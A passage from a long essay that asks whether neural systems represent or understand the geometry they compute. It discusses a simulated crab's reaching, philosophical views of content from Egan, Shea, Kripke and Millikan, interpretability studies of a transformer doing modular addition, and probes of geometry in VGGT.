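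This is better evidence of a shared method than a match between outputs would be. Many mechanisms can add an eye angle to a retinal angle, but most wouldn't produce units with those responses. It isn't proof, because the other half of the neurons didn't match, and networks with similar inputs and the same task may develop similar units anyway. Mazzoni (1990) thought the result suggested that the network and area 7a share some basic feature, such as layers or learning from errors, but doubted that brains learn by backpropagation. He and his colleagues trained a similar network with a more biologically plausible procedure based on reward and penalty, and it also learned the transformation.

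No single cell in area 7a gives the spot's direction from the head for every position of the eyes. That information is spread across many cells, and another part of the system would have to combine their responses to use it. Recordings from the cells don't show that any part does this, and finding out would require intervening on the cells.

### Whether the crab represents where its food is

Physical objects can solve geometrical problems without representing anything. If you put four pins between two glass plates, at the corners of a 12 cm by 10 cm rectangle, and dip the plates in soapy water, the film that forms between them can join the pins with a network of lines about 29.3 cm long, which is the shortest possible. Surface tension pulls the film into that shape. A mathematician can describe the outcome as minimising length, but no part of the film represents the length of any other part.

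The crab is different because activity in its upper sheet is separate from the food and can fail to match the food's position. If a prism in front of the right eye made it settle at 125 degrees instead of 135 while the food stayed at (0, 4), the lines of sight would cross at about (0.7, 4.7), and the claw would go there and miss by about 1 unit. The active crossing normally carries information about where the food is, and the arm uses that information, but in this case the crossing sends the claw to the wrong place. This meets the conditions for representation in the strict sense, provided that the place is wrong for the crab itself and not merely in our way of talking.

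Frances Egan, in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), accepts that the internal states we call representations are real causes of behaviour, but denies that they have a content, or subject matter, regardless of what anyone is trying to explain. On her view, saying that an active crossing in the crab means "food at (0, 4)" adds what she calls a gloss to a theory that is complete without it.

According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the theory itself specifies a mathematical function, the procedure that computes it, and the physical states that correspond to its inputs and outputs. One of her examples is a motor system that subtracts vectors. If the claw is at (3, 1) and the food is at (0, 4), subtracting the claw's position from the food's gives (−3, 3), the movement the claw has to make. The inputs and outputs represent vectors only in the sense that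 the theorist describes a causal process with the structure of subtraction in those terms. Egan sees little point in asking whether they *really* represent vectors.

The theory also includes facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that both eyes usually point at the same piece of food. On Egan's view, these facts explain why a device that computes this function succeeds in reaching. The same two sheets, connected to two dials and a pair of valves in a factory, would compute the same function with no food involved. Talk of content is still useful because the research probably began with the question of how an animal knows where an object is. The gloss connects the causal explanation to that question and lets us sort the crab's reaches into correct ones and mistakes. On this account, though, a state can be mistaken only relative to a gloss.

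A reader of Egan's summary objected that the theorist needs the gloss from the start, since calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan replied that what a theory is meant to explain may involve content even if the explanation does not. This reply seems right, though limited. For example, we can ask how a crab finds its food and get an answer about fibres and connections.

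It is harder to see how she can keep the states fully real while making their content depend on our interests. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". Each fibre in the crab's upper sheet has a temperature, a thickness and a chemical composition, but we single out the active crossings because their activity depends on where the eyes point and the arm moves according to it. If those two relations determine which states matter, they may also largely determine what the states are about. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, has a different worry. If an explanation must be limited to causal processes to count as scientific, then the absence of content from scientific explanations of the brain is no evidence that content is less real than what those explanations include.

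### Searle's wall and Shea's reply

John Searle thought that even the mathematical description depends on an observer. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that computation, unlike mass, is not a feature of the physical world, and that a physical process is a computation only if someone assigns symbols to its states. He suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a big enough wall would contain some pattern of molecules with the same structure as the program. If so, we learn hardly anything about a crab from the statement that its brain computes joint angles, because the statement mainly reflects how an observer interprets the brain.

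The wall is a poor comparison for Churchland's two sheets, because the connections between the sheets determine where the crab's arm would go if the food were elsewhere. To match a wall to WordStar, we have to know already what the program does and then pair its steps with molecular movements one by one. We can't use that pairing to work out what would have happened if someone had pressed a different key. In the crab, if the eyes were at 60 and 120 degrees, a different pair of fibres would be active and the upper arm would go to about 30 degrees, whether or not anyone had described how the sheets work.

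Searle could accept all this and reply that it shows only that the sheets have a complicated causal structure. Egan would agree about the structure and say that this is what a computational description captures. Neither would accept that the structure gives the sheets a subject matter of their own.

Nicholas Shea thinks it can, given the right history. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he argues that an internal state has content when it stands in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as reliably varying with the location of food, and the system uses that relation to perform one of its functions, such as touching the food. Roughly, a result becomes a system's function if the system produces it across a range of conditions and evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has helped preserve it. Shea also allows for functions that come from deliberate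 design.

On this view, a real crab that eats because its reaches succeed has states that represent where food is, even if no scientist ever studies it. The reply to Searle is that walls have no such functions. The reply to Egan is that content explains something the list of causes leaves out. We can trace the signals in one successful reach and one failure without seeing that the active crossing matched the food's position in every success. Egan can answer that the regular connection between crossings and food positions explains the successes just as well, and that calling the connection "content" adds only a label. This is the main disagreement, and it's partly about what we want from an explanation.

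Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, are closer to Shea. They expected a theory to explain "aboutness" as a neurobiological relation, in terms of how nervous systems evolve and develop and what information a species needs. Others would drop content for simple cases. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if arguments like Egan's succeed, they give reason to think that some forms of cognition have no content.

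Churchland's simulated crab has no evolutionary history and never eats. If it represents anything on Shea's view, that is because Churchland designed it to reach for what it sees. Its content would then depend on its maker, unlike a living crab's. A trained network such as Zipser and Andersen's is an intermediate case. People chose the task and the correct answers, but training kept the weights that reduced the error, and Shea thinks this kind of process can give a state a function.

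### What makes a wrong reach an error

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a problem about error. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and asked what makes it true that she has been adding all along. She might have been following a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for smaller numbers and the answer 5 for anything else. Her past answers fit both rules. Appealing to how she is disposed to answer new questions doesn't help, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and her dispositions don't determine which of her answers are mistakes.

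Kripke thought that a machine could not settle the matter, even though its construction seems to fix what it will do. A physical machine can handle only finitely many inputs, and its parts can melt or slip. If a gear slips and the machine gives a strange answer, we say that it has malfunctioned, but the machine with its slipping gear also correctly computes some other function. It counts as malfunctioning only relative to the program its designer intended, and that intention is not part of the physical object.

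The crab can go wrong in this way too. Suppose a vertical fibre has grown slightly out of place, so that eyes at 45 and 135 degrees always send the upper arm to 25 degrees instead of 17. We could say that the crab computes Churchland's function with one error or a slightly different function without error, and its fibres fit both descriptions. Churchland can call the reach a mistake because he wrote the equations and meant the claw to touch the food. Kripke's argument implies that if the same object had fallen from the sky, nothing in its construction would make either description correct.

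Whether the soap film's result counts as an error depends on what the film is being used for. The film doesn't always form the shortest network. With the same four pins, it can settle into another stable pattern about 30.8 cm long, 1.5 cm longer than the shortest one. That is a wrong answer for an engineer who is using the film to find the shortest route. Apart from that use, there is no error, because surface tension has simply pulled the film into a shape that any small change would make longer.

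For a living crab, Ruth Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) offers a possible answer that doesn't involve a designer. A male hoverfly chases passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how their image moves across his eye. Many rules fit all the turns that male hoverflies have made, but Millikan argued that only one explains why those turns led to mating and so why the mechanism survived. A fly that breaks this rule makes an error even if nobody observes it. By the same reasoning, a real crab that misses makes an error because its ancestors survived by touching their food.

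This account explains the crab's goal better than its geometry. Touching food explains why the mechanism survived, so a claw that stops 1 unit short has failed. But natural selection would have favoured any mechanism that got the claw close enough to eat. If the crab's ancestors never found food more than 10 units away, we can't infer from their success whether the mechanism was supposed to follow Churchland's equations at 12 units or some other rule that agrees with them up to 10. Millikan can say that the simplest rule behind the past successes also covers the new distance. Kripke's sceptic would ask why the rule that is simplest for the theorist should be the one the crab was following.

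## A network that adds numbers by rotating a circle

The crab's task is spatial regardless of how the crab performs it. A network whose task is only arithmetic can still have geometry inside it. The best-studied example does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 makes 13. Clock time works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so seven hours after 9 o'clock is 4 o'clock.

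Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to do these sums and then worked out how it did them (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. They coded each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

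### From numbers to angles and back

The network first replaces each label with its embedding, a list of 128 values adjusted during training. These values place the 113 numbers at equal intervals around a circle. On the simplest such circle, each number is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees, further round than the one before it. That puts 110 at 350.4 degrees and 5 at 15.9. The two angles add up to 366.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 6.4 degrees, the position of 2. The network doesn't have to check whether the total passed 112, because a full turn ends where it started.

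The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. According to Nanda and colleagues, it combines two angles x and y using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 110 are (0.986, −0.166) and those of 5 are (0.962, 0.274). The identities combine them into (0.994, 0.111), the position of 2.

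To pick an answer, the network scores each of the 113 candidates by the cosine of the angle between the combined point and the candidate's own position. The candidate 2 scores 1 and all the others score less, but 3 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could put 3 ahead.

The real network avoids this by using five circles at once. Each step on these circles is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as long as on the simplest one, and this multiple is called the circle's frequency. At frequency 14, for example, 110 is at 226.2 degrees and 5 is at 223.0. After a full turn is subtracted, these add up to 89.2 degrees, which is again the position of 2. But 3 is now 44.6 degrees away from 2, and even further away on the other four circles. If all five circles count equally, 2 scores 5 and 3 scores about −2. Some wrong answers are close to 2 on one or two circles, but none is close on all five.

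### The evidence for the circles

The network soon got every training pair right, but for a long time it got most of the test pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the method had been developing for thousands of passes before the jump, which looks like a sudden insight. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it was memorising answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied more and more on the circles for the training pairs, although its results hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed them because the circles produce the answers with smaller weights.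 Without this penalty or something similar, the jump did not happen. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still explains the jump in much the same way.

The main evidence for the circles comes from Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence of values into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were non-negligible in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. A sum of cosines at these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

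A wave pattern could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also removed parts of the network's calculation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's errors much larger. Keeping only those five reduced its measured error by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing. The network therefore uses the circles and depends on very little else.

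There is no doubt about which function the network computes, because it accepts only 113 labels in each position and a computer can check all 12,769 pairs in moments. Kripke's sceptic could ask what rule the crab was following at distances its ancestors never encountered, but this network has no inputs beyond those pairs. Researchers can still be wrong about how the network computes the function.

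### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that they did not all combine the angles the same way. The paper calls the method described above the "clock" and a new one the "pizza". Both start by placing the numbers around circles. The clock then adds the angles, which requires multiplying cosines and sines. The pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions, inside the circle, and needs no multiplication.

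A clock face shows why the halfway point is enough. The numbers 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 2. The same is true of 12 and 4, which also add up to 4 modulo 12. The numbers 10 and 6 add up to 4 as well, but their halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 therefore has its halfway point on the line from 2 to 8. Each of the other totals has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the point is on.

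This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the totals are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some nearly are, and the pizza network's scores for those pairs were weak. It made up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the clock network still got them all right.

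Both networks had perfect accuracy when complete. Ordinary training seemed to have produced two methods for the same sums, unlike the two methods we could invent for a quarter turn. The researchers could move networks from one method to the other by changing the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input affect how the network processes another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this contrast in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The modulus 113 is prime, so the network can't use factors like this. Instead, each circle favours a group of candidates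 that are close together on that circle, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. Five circles are enough for 113 numbers because the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the values going into the layer of ordinary neurons in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, a clock should produce a circle there, but the values formed a filled disc, as in a pizza network. They found the same pattern in hundreds of networks that they trained themselves. But in one design, which kept the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, the values formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers regard the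 disc as a flattened torus, so they think all the designs share one basic geometry.

If they are right, the network still computes something close to the angle of the sum, but it doesn't multiply cosines and sines early on. Removing a frequency would have damaged both a clock and a pizza, so that kind of ablation could not have shown which one the network used. The experiments used a modulus of 59, but McCracken and colleagues tried many others and found that the modulus made little difference.

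Research in 2026 has concentrated on how the circles arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with 512 neurons and no attention. After training, each neuron had a single frequency and gave only a noisy signal, but the neurons that shared a frequency had evenly spread starting points on the circle, so their errors cancelled out. Each neuron's frequency was the one that happened to be strongest and best aligned in its random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not produce circles just because they can solve the problem, and looks for the reason they arise in the statistics of the training examples.

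### A circle inside, but not as the subject

None of this work disputes that circles play a part, but the network may still know nothing about circles. People read the angle of a clock's hour hand to learn the time, not to learn about angles. Similarly, the point at 6.4 degrees stands for the answer 2. Like the active crossing in the crab, it meets the conditions for representation in the strict sense, but it represents a number, and the circle is only the means of representing it. The computer's memory contains no physical circle, only pairs of values whose squares add up to a constant.

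Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, describe another case. Their networks learned to predict only the next symbol in a sequence, but their activations formed geometric shapes. For one source of symbols, the activations matched points in a slice through the ball that physicists use to represent the states of a quantum bit. Each point corresponded to a set of expectations about later symbols. Networks with random weights fitted the shapes much less well, so training had produced the geometry.

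It is less obvious that the adding network's task is arithmetic, because it can also be read as geometry. Imagine a wheel with 113 notches, and let each label stand for turning the wheel by that many notches. A turn of 110 followed by a turn of 5 leaves the wheel where a turn of 2 would. If we read the labels this way, the network correctly answers every question about combining turns, with no change to its weights.

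As with the bookkeeper who swaps two balances, the calculation is the same whichever subject we choose. Egan would say that both subjects are glosses. On Shea's account, training gives the network's states a function, but this doesn't settle which reading is right, because training favoured the label "2" after "110" and "5", and that label is correct on both readings. The task is arithmetic because the researchers used the labels for numbers.

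### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

The network's outputs agree with the rule for addition modulo 113, but so would the outputs of a lookup table with 12,769 entries. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, but is guided by the rule only if the rule is among its causes. For that to happen, Quine thought, a person had to know the rule and be able to state it. He was criticising linguists who credited speakers with unconscious knowledge of one grammar when a different grammar would fit the same sentences.

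By Quine's standard, the network only fits the rule. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an intermediate standard. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 simple sentences. One theory of this language has 100 clauses, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how they combine. A competent speaker's behaviour fits both theories. Evans suggested that she tacitly knows the shorter one if, for each clause, she has a single state that explains everything that depends on that clause. If she forgot one name, she would then stop understanding all ten sentences that contained it.

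Martin Davies turned this idea into three conditions in 1990, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies them to language models. Roughly, semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings in terms of which we can state the rule; syntactic structure requires the input states to have features that correspond to those meanings and affect what happens next; and causal systematicity requires a common mechanism to be responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. A system that meets these conditions does more than conform to the rule, even if the rule isn't written down anywhere inside it.

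The adding network can also be described by a long theory or a short one. The long theory lists 12,769 sums. The short theory has 114 clauses, of which 113 each give the angle for one number and the last is the rule that the angles add. We can apply Davies's conditions to the short theory one by one.

The network is easy to describe semantically, at least if we accept the researchers' decision that the labels stand for numbers. It also has syntactic structure, because the embedding of 5 is the same in 5 + 71 as in 5 + 110. This doesn't prove much, since the transformer gave each label a constant embedding even while it was only memorising.

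The training history shows why causal systematicity is the real test. Once the network had memorised the training pairs, its answers to them fitted the rule, and they still fitted it as the circles replaced memorisation, so the behaviour stayed the same while its cause changed. By the end, deleting ten directions ruined the network's performance, as we would expect if all the sums had a common cause. A stricter test would be to turn the combined point on every circle by one step, which is 44.6 degrees at frequency 14 and 111.5 degrees at frequency 35. If the short theory is correct, every answer should go up by 1.

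It is debatable whether five circles and hundreds of neurons count as one mechanism. Each neuron responds to only some pairs of numbers, and a pizza network with a single circle fails on pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. But the complete network uses the same few circles for every sum, so it seems to meet the condition approximately.

If this is tacit knowledge, it isn't knowledge of the rule we would teach a child, because no part of the network subtracts 113 when the total is 113 or more. If the network really uses a pizza-like disc, it isn't tacit knowledge of the trigonometric identities either. A claim about tacit knowledge is a claim about what causes the network's answers, so new experiments can overturn it even when all the answers are correct.

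Davies himself denied that the more complex neural networks qualified. One difficulty is finding a feature of the input states that always goes with one meaning and always has the same effects. Such networks typically spread a meaning over many units, each of which also helps to carry other meanings.

Budding replies that features of the transformer architecture allow it to meet the conditions. For example, the embedding layer gives each word the same initial list of values wherever it appears. She also cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Afterwards, the model also produced text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. A single change that alters many related answers is good evidence of a common cause, though Budding calls the evidence so far preliminary. The case for the adding network is stronger,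 because researchers can examine the whole network and test every possible input.

Some philosophers would accept all this and still object to the word "knowledge". Budding notes that knowledge usually requires belief, and that belief would need concepts. The adding network can't use 5 for anything except these sums, so it is hard to credit it with the concept of five. "Tacit knowledge" in Davies's sense may then be a slightly misleading name for a well-organised cause of correct answers.

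### Whether the network understands addition

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) goes further, using this network as its main example of "principled understanding", the highest of three levels of understanding it distinguishes. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, and at the next it connects facts about the world. A model with principled understanding replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that covers them all.

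They argue that the network satisfies the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. Its procedure depends on true mathematical facts and brings thousands of separate sums under one principle. It is also more compact than a list of answers and works for sums not in the training data. They even find something like justification in the procedure's wide scope, its consistent use and the pressure towards simplicity from weight decay.

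The wheel with 113 notches is a problem for this argument. If we turn it by 110 notches and then by 5, it stops at 2. The wheel depends on geometrical facts and gives the right answer to all 12,769 sums without storing any of them. Nobody would say that the wheel understands addition, so the conditions must leave something out.

Beckmann and Queloz could reply that somebody designed the wheel, whereas the network acquired its procedure from examples. That is a real difference, but only in how the two procedures came about. If that is what matters, some of the credit should go to the training process. A penalty that the researchers chose also pushed the network towards simplicity, and without it the network would have gone on memorising.

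People also owe their understanding to past learning, so the network's training can't disqualify it from understanding. But a student who understands modular addition can do more with it than the network can. She can see that subtraction means turning the other way, switch to a modulus of 114, and explain why the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The network gives the same answer to 110 + 5 and 5 + 110, but it has no way of using this fact. Beckmann and Queloz partly concede this by calling the network's understanding "crystallized", because the procedure is fixed once training ends.

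Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who compares networks to climate models. A climate model can contain patterns an expert would recognise as jet streams, but nobody thinks the model understands them. They reply with the example of Othello-GPT, a language model that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's activations with a simple probe, and when they changed that state, the model made moves that were legal on the altered board. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the model's directions for neighbouring squares were close together, roughly reproducing the grid, but they did not test whether the model relies on this layout.

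A similar defence works well for the circles, which are easy to read and necessary to the network. It shows that the structure is real and has effects, but the same is true of the notches on the wheel. Their claim is easiest to defend as a comparison. Like the student, the network has one procedure in place of many separate facts, and this is part of what it takes to understand addition. There is also evidence that large language models use several frequencies when they add, so this may not be limited to toy examples.

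### What the theorists knew

Nanda and colleagues knew the trigonometric identities before they began. They report that finding them in the network still took "significant amounts of manual effort", even though they could inspect every weight. Knowing an identity is different from knowing that a particular network uses it. They could have proved the identities for any angles, but their claim about the network depends on experiments, and later researchers have disputed part of it.

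A theorist who has to add 110 and 5 modulo 113 will probably subtract 113 from 115 without thinking about circles. She can state the identities, but she doesn't use them to add. The network's answers do depend on the circles, although it can't state anything about them. If knowing the geometry means being able to say what is true of circles and why, only the theorist knows it.

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, found that a network can be hard to explain even when its task is simple geometry. Their network estimated the radius of a disc in the centre of an image. It had one small filter applied across the image, one nonlinear step and one weighted sum. The researchers had created the images and understood the task completely, but they couldn't tell from looking at the trained weights how most of them contributed to the estimate.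 To find out, they worked out mathematically what the weights would have to be, starting with a simpler, one-dimensional version.

In that version, the disc becomes a bright band on a dark line. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and the band has its centre at 0.5 and a radius of 0.2, so its edges are at 0.3 and 0.7. The filter responds to changes in brightness, producing a positive peak at 0.3 and a negative one at 0.7. The height of the peaks depends on the contrast between the band and the background, which is unrelated to the radius. The network removes this dependence by adding a small constant everywhere and then replacing negative values with zero. The value at 0.7 is then zero whatever the contrast, and the values around it equal the constant. The final weights are zero on the left half of the line and decrease steadily across the right half, so the output depends only on where the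 zero is.

For discs, the network does much the same thing across a wedge of the image. Dagès and colleagues describe its method as a mixture of measuring along a line and measuring part of the perimeter. When they also included dark discs on bright backgrounds, the network failed. They showed that, under mild assumptions, the one-dimensional network was too simple to handle both kinds of band, and wrote that it could not "correctly learn the concept of a radius". A second filter layer would solve this.

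Even the successful network can only weakly be said to have that concept. In the one-dimensional version, it finds the right-hand edge of a band, which gives the correct radius only if the band is centred. If we moved the band 0.1 to the right without changing its size, the zero would move to 0.8 and the network would output a radius of 0.3. Its task is geometric, but its method uses less geometry than the adding network's. Other researchers have measured the Sun's disc in real images using a network with ten filter layers, which Dagès and colleagues considered far too complex to understand in this way.

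## Networks that rebuild a three-dimensional scene from photographs

The network that measured a disc performed a geometric task on a flat image. Newer, much larger networks take several photographs of a place and estimate where each camera stood and how far away everything in the pictures was. Mathematicians worked out the geometry of this problem long before such networks existed, so researchers know which relation to look for inside one.

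### How one photograph constrains another

Suppose two cameras photograph the same lamp from different positions. The lamp's position in the first photograph gives its direction from the first camera but not its distance, so it could be anywhere along a ray. That ray would appear as a line in the second photograph, and the lamp must be somewhere on that line. Geometers call this line an epipolar line, and the study of such relations is epipolar geometry.

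If x₁ and x₂ are the lamp's positions in the two photographs, each written as three numbers (x, y, 1), the constraint is

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

Here F, the fundamental matrix, is a grid of nine numbers. Multiplying F by x₁ gives three numbers, a, b and c, which define the line ax + by + c = 0 in the second photograph. The rest of the formula checks whether x₂ is on that line. Everything in F comes from the cameras:

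F = K₂⁻ᵀ [t]× R K₁⁻¹

R is the rotation between the two cameras, t is the displacement between them, and [t]× is that displacement rearranged as a matrix. K₁ and K₂ contain the cameras' internal settings, mainly their focal lengths.

In the simplest case, the second camera is 10 cm to the right of the first and faces the same way. In suitable units, an object X cm to the right, Y cm up and Z cm ahead of a camera appears at (X/Z, Y/Z). R and both Ks then have no effect, and the rows of F are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 10) and (0, −10, 0). A lamp 20 cm to the right, 10 cm up and 100 cm ahead of the first camera appears at (0.2, 0.1). Multiplying F by (0.2, 0.1, 1) gives (0, 10, −1), which represents the line 10y − 1 = 0, or y = 0.1. The lamp must therefore appear at the same height in the second photograph, and it does, at (0.1, 0.1). A match at (0.1, 0.15) must be wrong, because 10y − 1 would be 0.5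 instead of 0.

An object on the same ray but only 50 cm ahead would appear in the second photograph at (0, 0.1), further along the same line. F gives the line on which to look for the match, and the match's position on that line gives the distance, which is 10 cm divided by the sideways shift. This is the same triangle that two eyes form, but F doesn't fix the length of its base. Placing the cameras 20 cm apart instead of 10 would double every number in F and leave every line where it was.

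If the cameras don't face the same way, the lines usually slant, and they all cross at the point where the second photograph would show the first camera.

Traditional reconstruction programs use the constraint in reverse, to solve for F. They pick out distinctive points in both photographs and match them by appearance. Each match supplies one equation, and because the overall scale of F doesn't matter, eight matches are enough. The programs then work out the cameras' positions and the distances. A few bad matches can ruin the answer, so most programs also run RANSAC, which tries many small samples of matches and keeps the solution that fits the most matches.

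### Finding the constraint inside VGGT

VGGT, the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer, rebuilds the scene in one pass, without a separate matching step. It cuts each photograph into 1,369 small patches and turns each patch into a list of values. It also keeps another list for each photograph, called a "camera token", which it uses at the end to compute that camera's position, direction and focal length. Its 24 layers of attention within single photographs alternate with 24 layers of attention across all of them.

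In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Data Priors in VGGT*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) asked whether VGGT relies on geometry or on what scenes usually look like. A revised version also covers two related networks, DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3. They rendered pairs of pictures of computer-modelled objects, such as chairs and cars, so they knew the correct F for every pair. For each layer, they trained a separate probe, a small network with 512 hidden units, to predict F from the camera tokens. They measured the probe's error as roughly the distance, in pixels, between true matches and the lines they should be on according to the predicted F.

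The probes did badly in the early layers. The error dropped suddenly at around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling slightly until the last layer, even for kinds of object that were not in the probes' training data. The matrices from the later layers also had almost exactly the property that makes all the lines cross at one point, although the probes were not directly trained to produce it. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because any matrix close to the true F will nearly have the property too.

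VGGT was not trained to output F, but it was trained to output the cameras' positions, directions and settings, which are all the formula for F requires. A network that outputs these correctly must contain enough information to determine F, just as a program that outputs a rectangle's length and width contains enough to determine its area. VGGT also computes its own camera estimates from the camera token in the last layer, so finding F there was almost guaranteed. The informative result is the sudden change in the middle layers.

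### How much of the work the probe does

Getting F still requires multiplying the rotation, displacement and settings together, and a probe with 512 hidden units may be able to do that. Hewitt and Liang discussed this kind of problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to think of them as "craftspeople", whose results depend on more than the materials they receive.

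Their remedy is a control task, in which researchers train a second probe on the same activations but with random labels, about which the activations supposedly contain no information. If the first probe gets 95% of the real labels right and the second gets 90% of the random ones, most of the first probe's accuracy may come from its own capacity to fit labels. The difference between the two scores is called the probe's selectivity. For probes that predict numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses shuffled targets and reports how much lower the error is on the real task, as a proportion of the error on the shuffled one. If a probe for F missed by 2 pixels with the right matrices and by 20 pixels with matrices shuffled between pairs, the reduction would be 0.9.

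Control tasks also have a weakness, because a probe may use information in the network's activations even when it predicts random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on also got 74% of random labels right, only about 20 points less than on the real task. Each distinct word had one random label, so activations that identify the word may already contain all the probe needs.

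A shuffled control also wouldn't settle the question about F, because it could show that the probe hadn't memorised arbitrary matrices, but the probe might still have calculated F from a rotation and a displacement that the network represented. Comparing layers is more useful. The probes have the same design at every layer, so differences in their ability can't explain why some succeed and others fail. Something relevant becomes available in the middle of VGGT. It could be F, or the quantities needed to calculate F, with the probe doing the multiplication. One way to check would be to give the same kind of probe the true camera positions and settings as input. If it learned to produce F from those, it could do the last step by itself.

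*What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a network trained to read another network's activations can add. The task was to predict whether two photographs show any of the same surfaces, which VGGT wasn't trained to do either. Comparing VGGT's activations for the two photographs directly scored 0.50 out of 1 on one benchmark. Adding a network with about 7.5 million parameters, trained on labelled pairs, raised the score to 0.85. The best of several systems trained on the task without VGGT's activations scored 0.56, so the activations contributed a good deal. But the skill partly belongs to the added network, although the title describes it as something VGGT "knows".

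### Switching off the matches

A probe is not part of the network, so nothing it calculates can affect what the network does. Interventions avoid this problem. Bratulić and colleagues first looked for a likely cause of the sudden improvement and found it in the attention across photographs. Each layer of this attention has 16 heads, separate patterns of attention running in parallel, making 384 in all. For each patch in one photograph, they checked which patch in the other received the most attention from each head. In layers 10 to 16, several heads usually picked the patch that showed the same part of the object. Nobody had programmed this matching step, and it begins just before F becomes readable.

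Then they set the attention of chosen heads to zero. Doing this to the best-matching heads in the middle layers made the error in the epipolar geometry so large that they considered it complete failure. Doing the same to randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. Zeroing just two strong matching heads in a single layer did measurable damage.

These heads might do other things besides matching, so the researchers tried narrower interventions. They blocked attention from a patch to the whole other photograph, then to a block of patches around the correct match, and finally to the matching patch alone. The damage became smaller at each step. Blocking only the exact match had little effect for some combinations of heads, perhaps because the patches next to it are almost as useful. These results are what we would expect if the network relies on matches, though the researchers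 do not claim that it runs any particular textbook algorithm.

*RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study aimed at making VGGT faster, reached much the same result by different methods. A simpler probe and an intervention that shuffled part of the attention both placed the alignment of different views in layers 11 to 18. But skipping attention across photographs in all the later layers made VGGT's estimates of camera position very inaccurate, though it still reconstructed surfaces well. Bratulić and colleagues' knockouts therefore understate how much the late layers matter, probably because they removed only part of the late attention at a time.

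The related networks differ in which layers match points. Depth Anything 3 does so in its middle layers, at all three sizes tested and on both real and rendered images. In DUSt3R, the matching is strongest in the early layers.

### Blank patches and identical bottles

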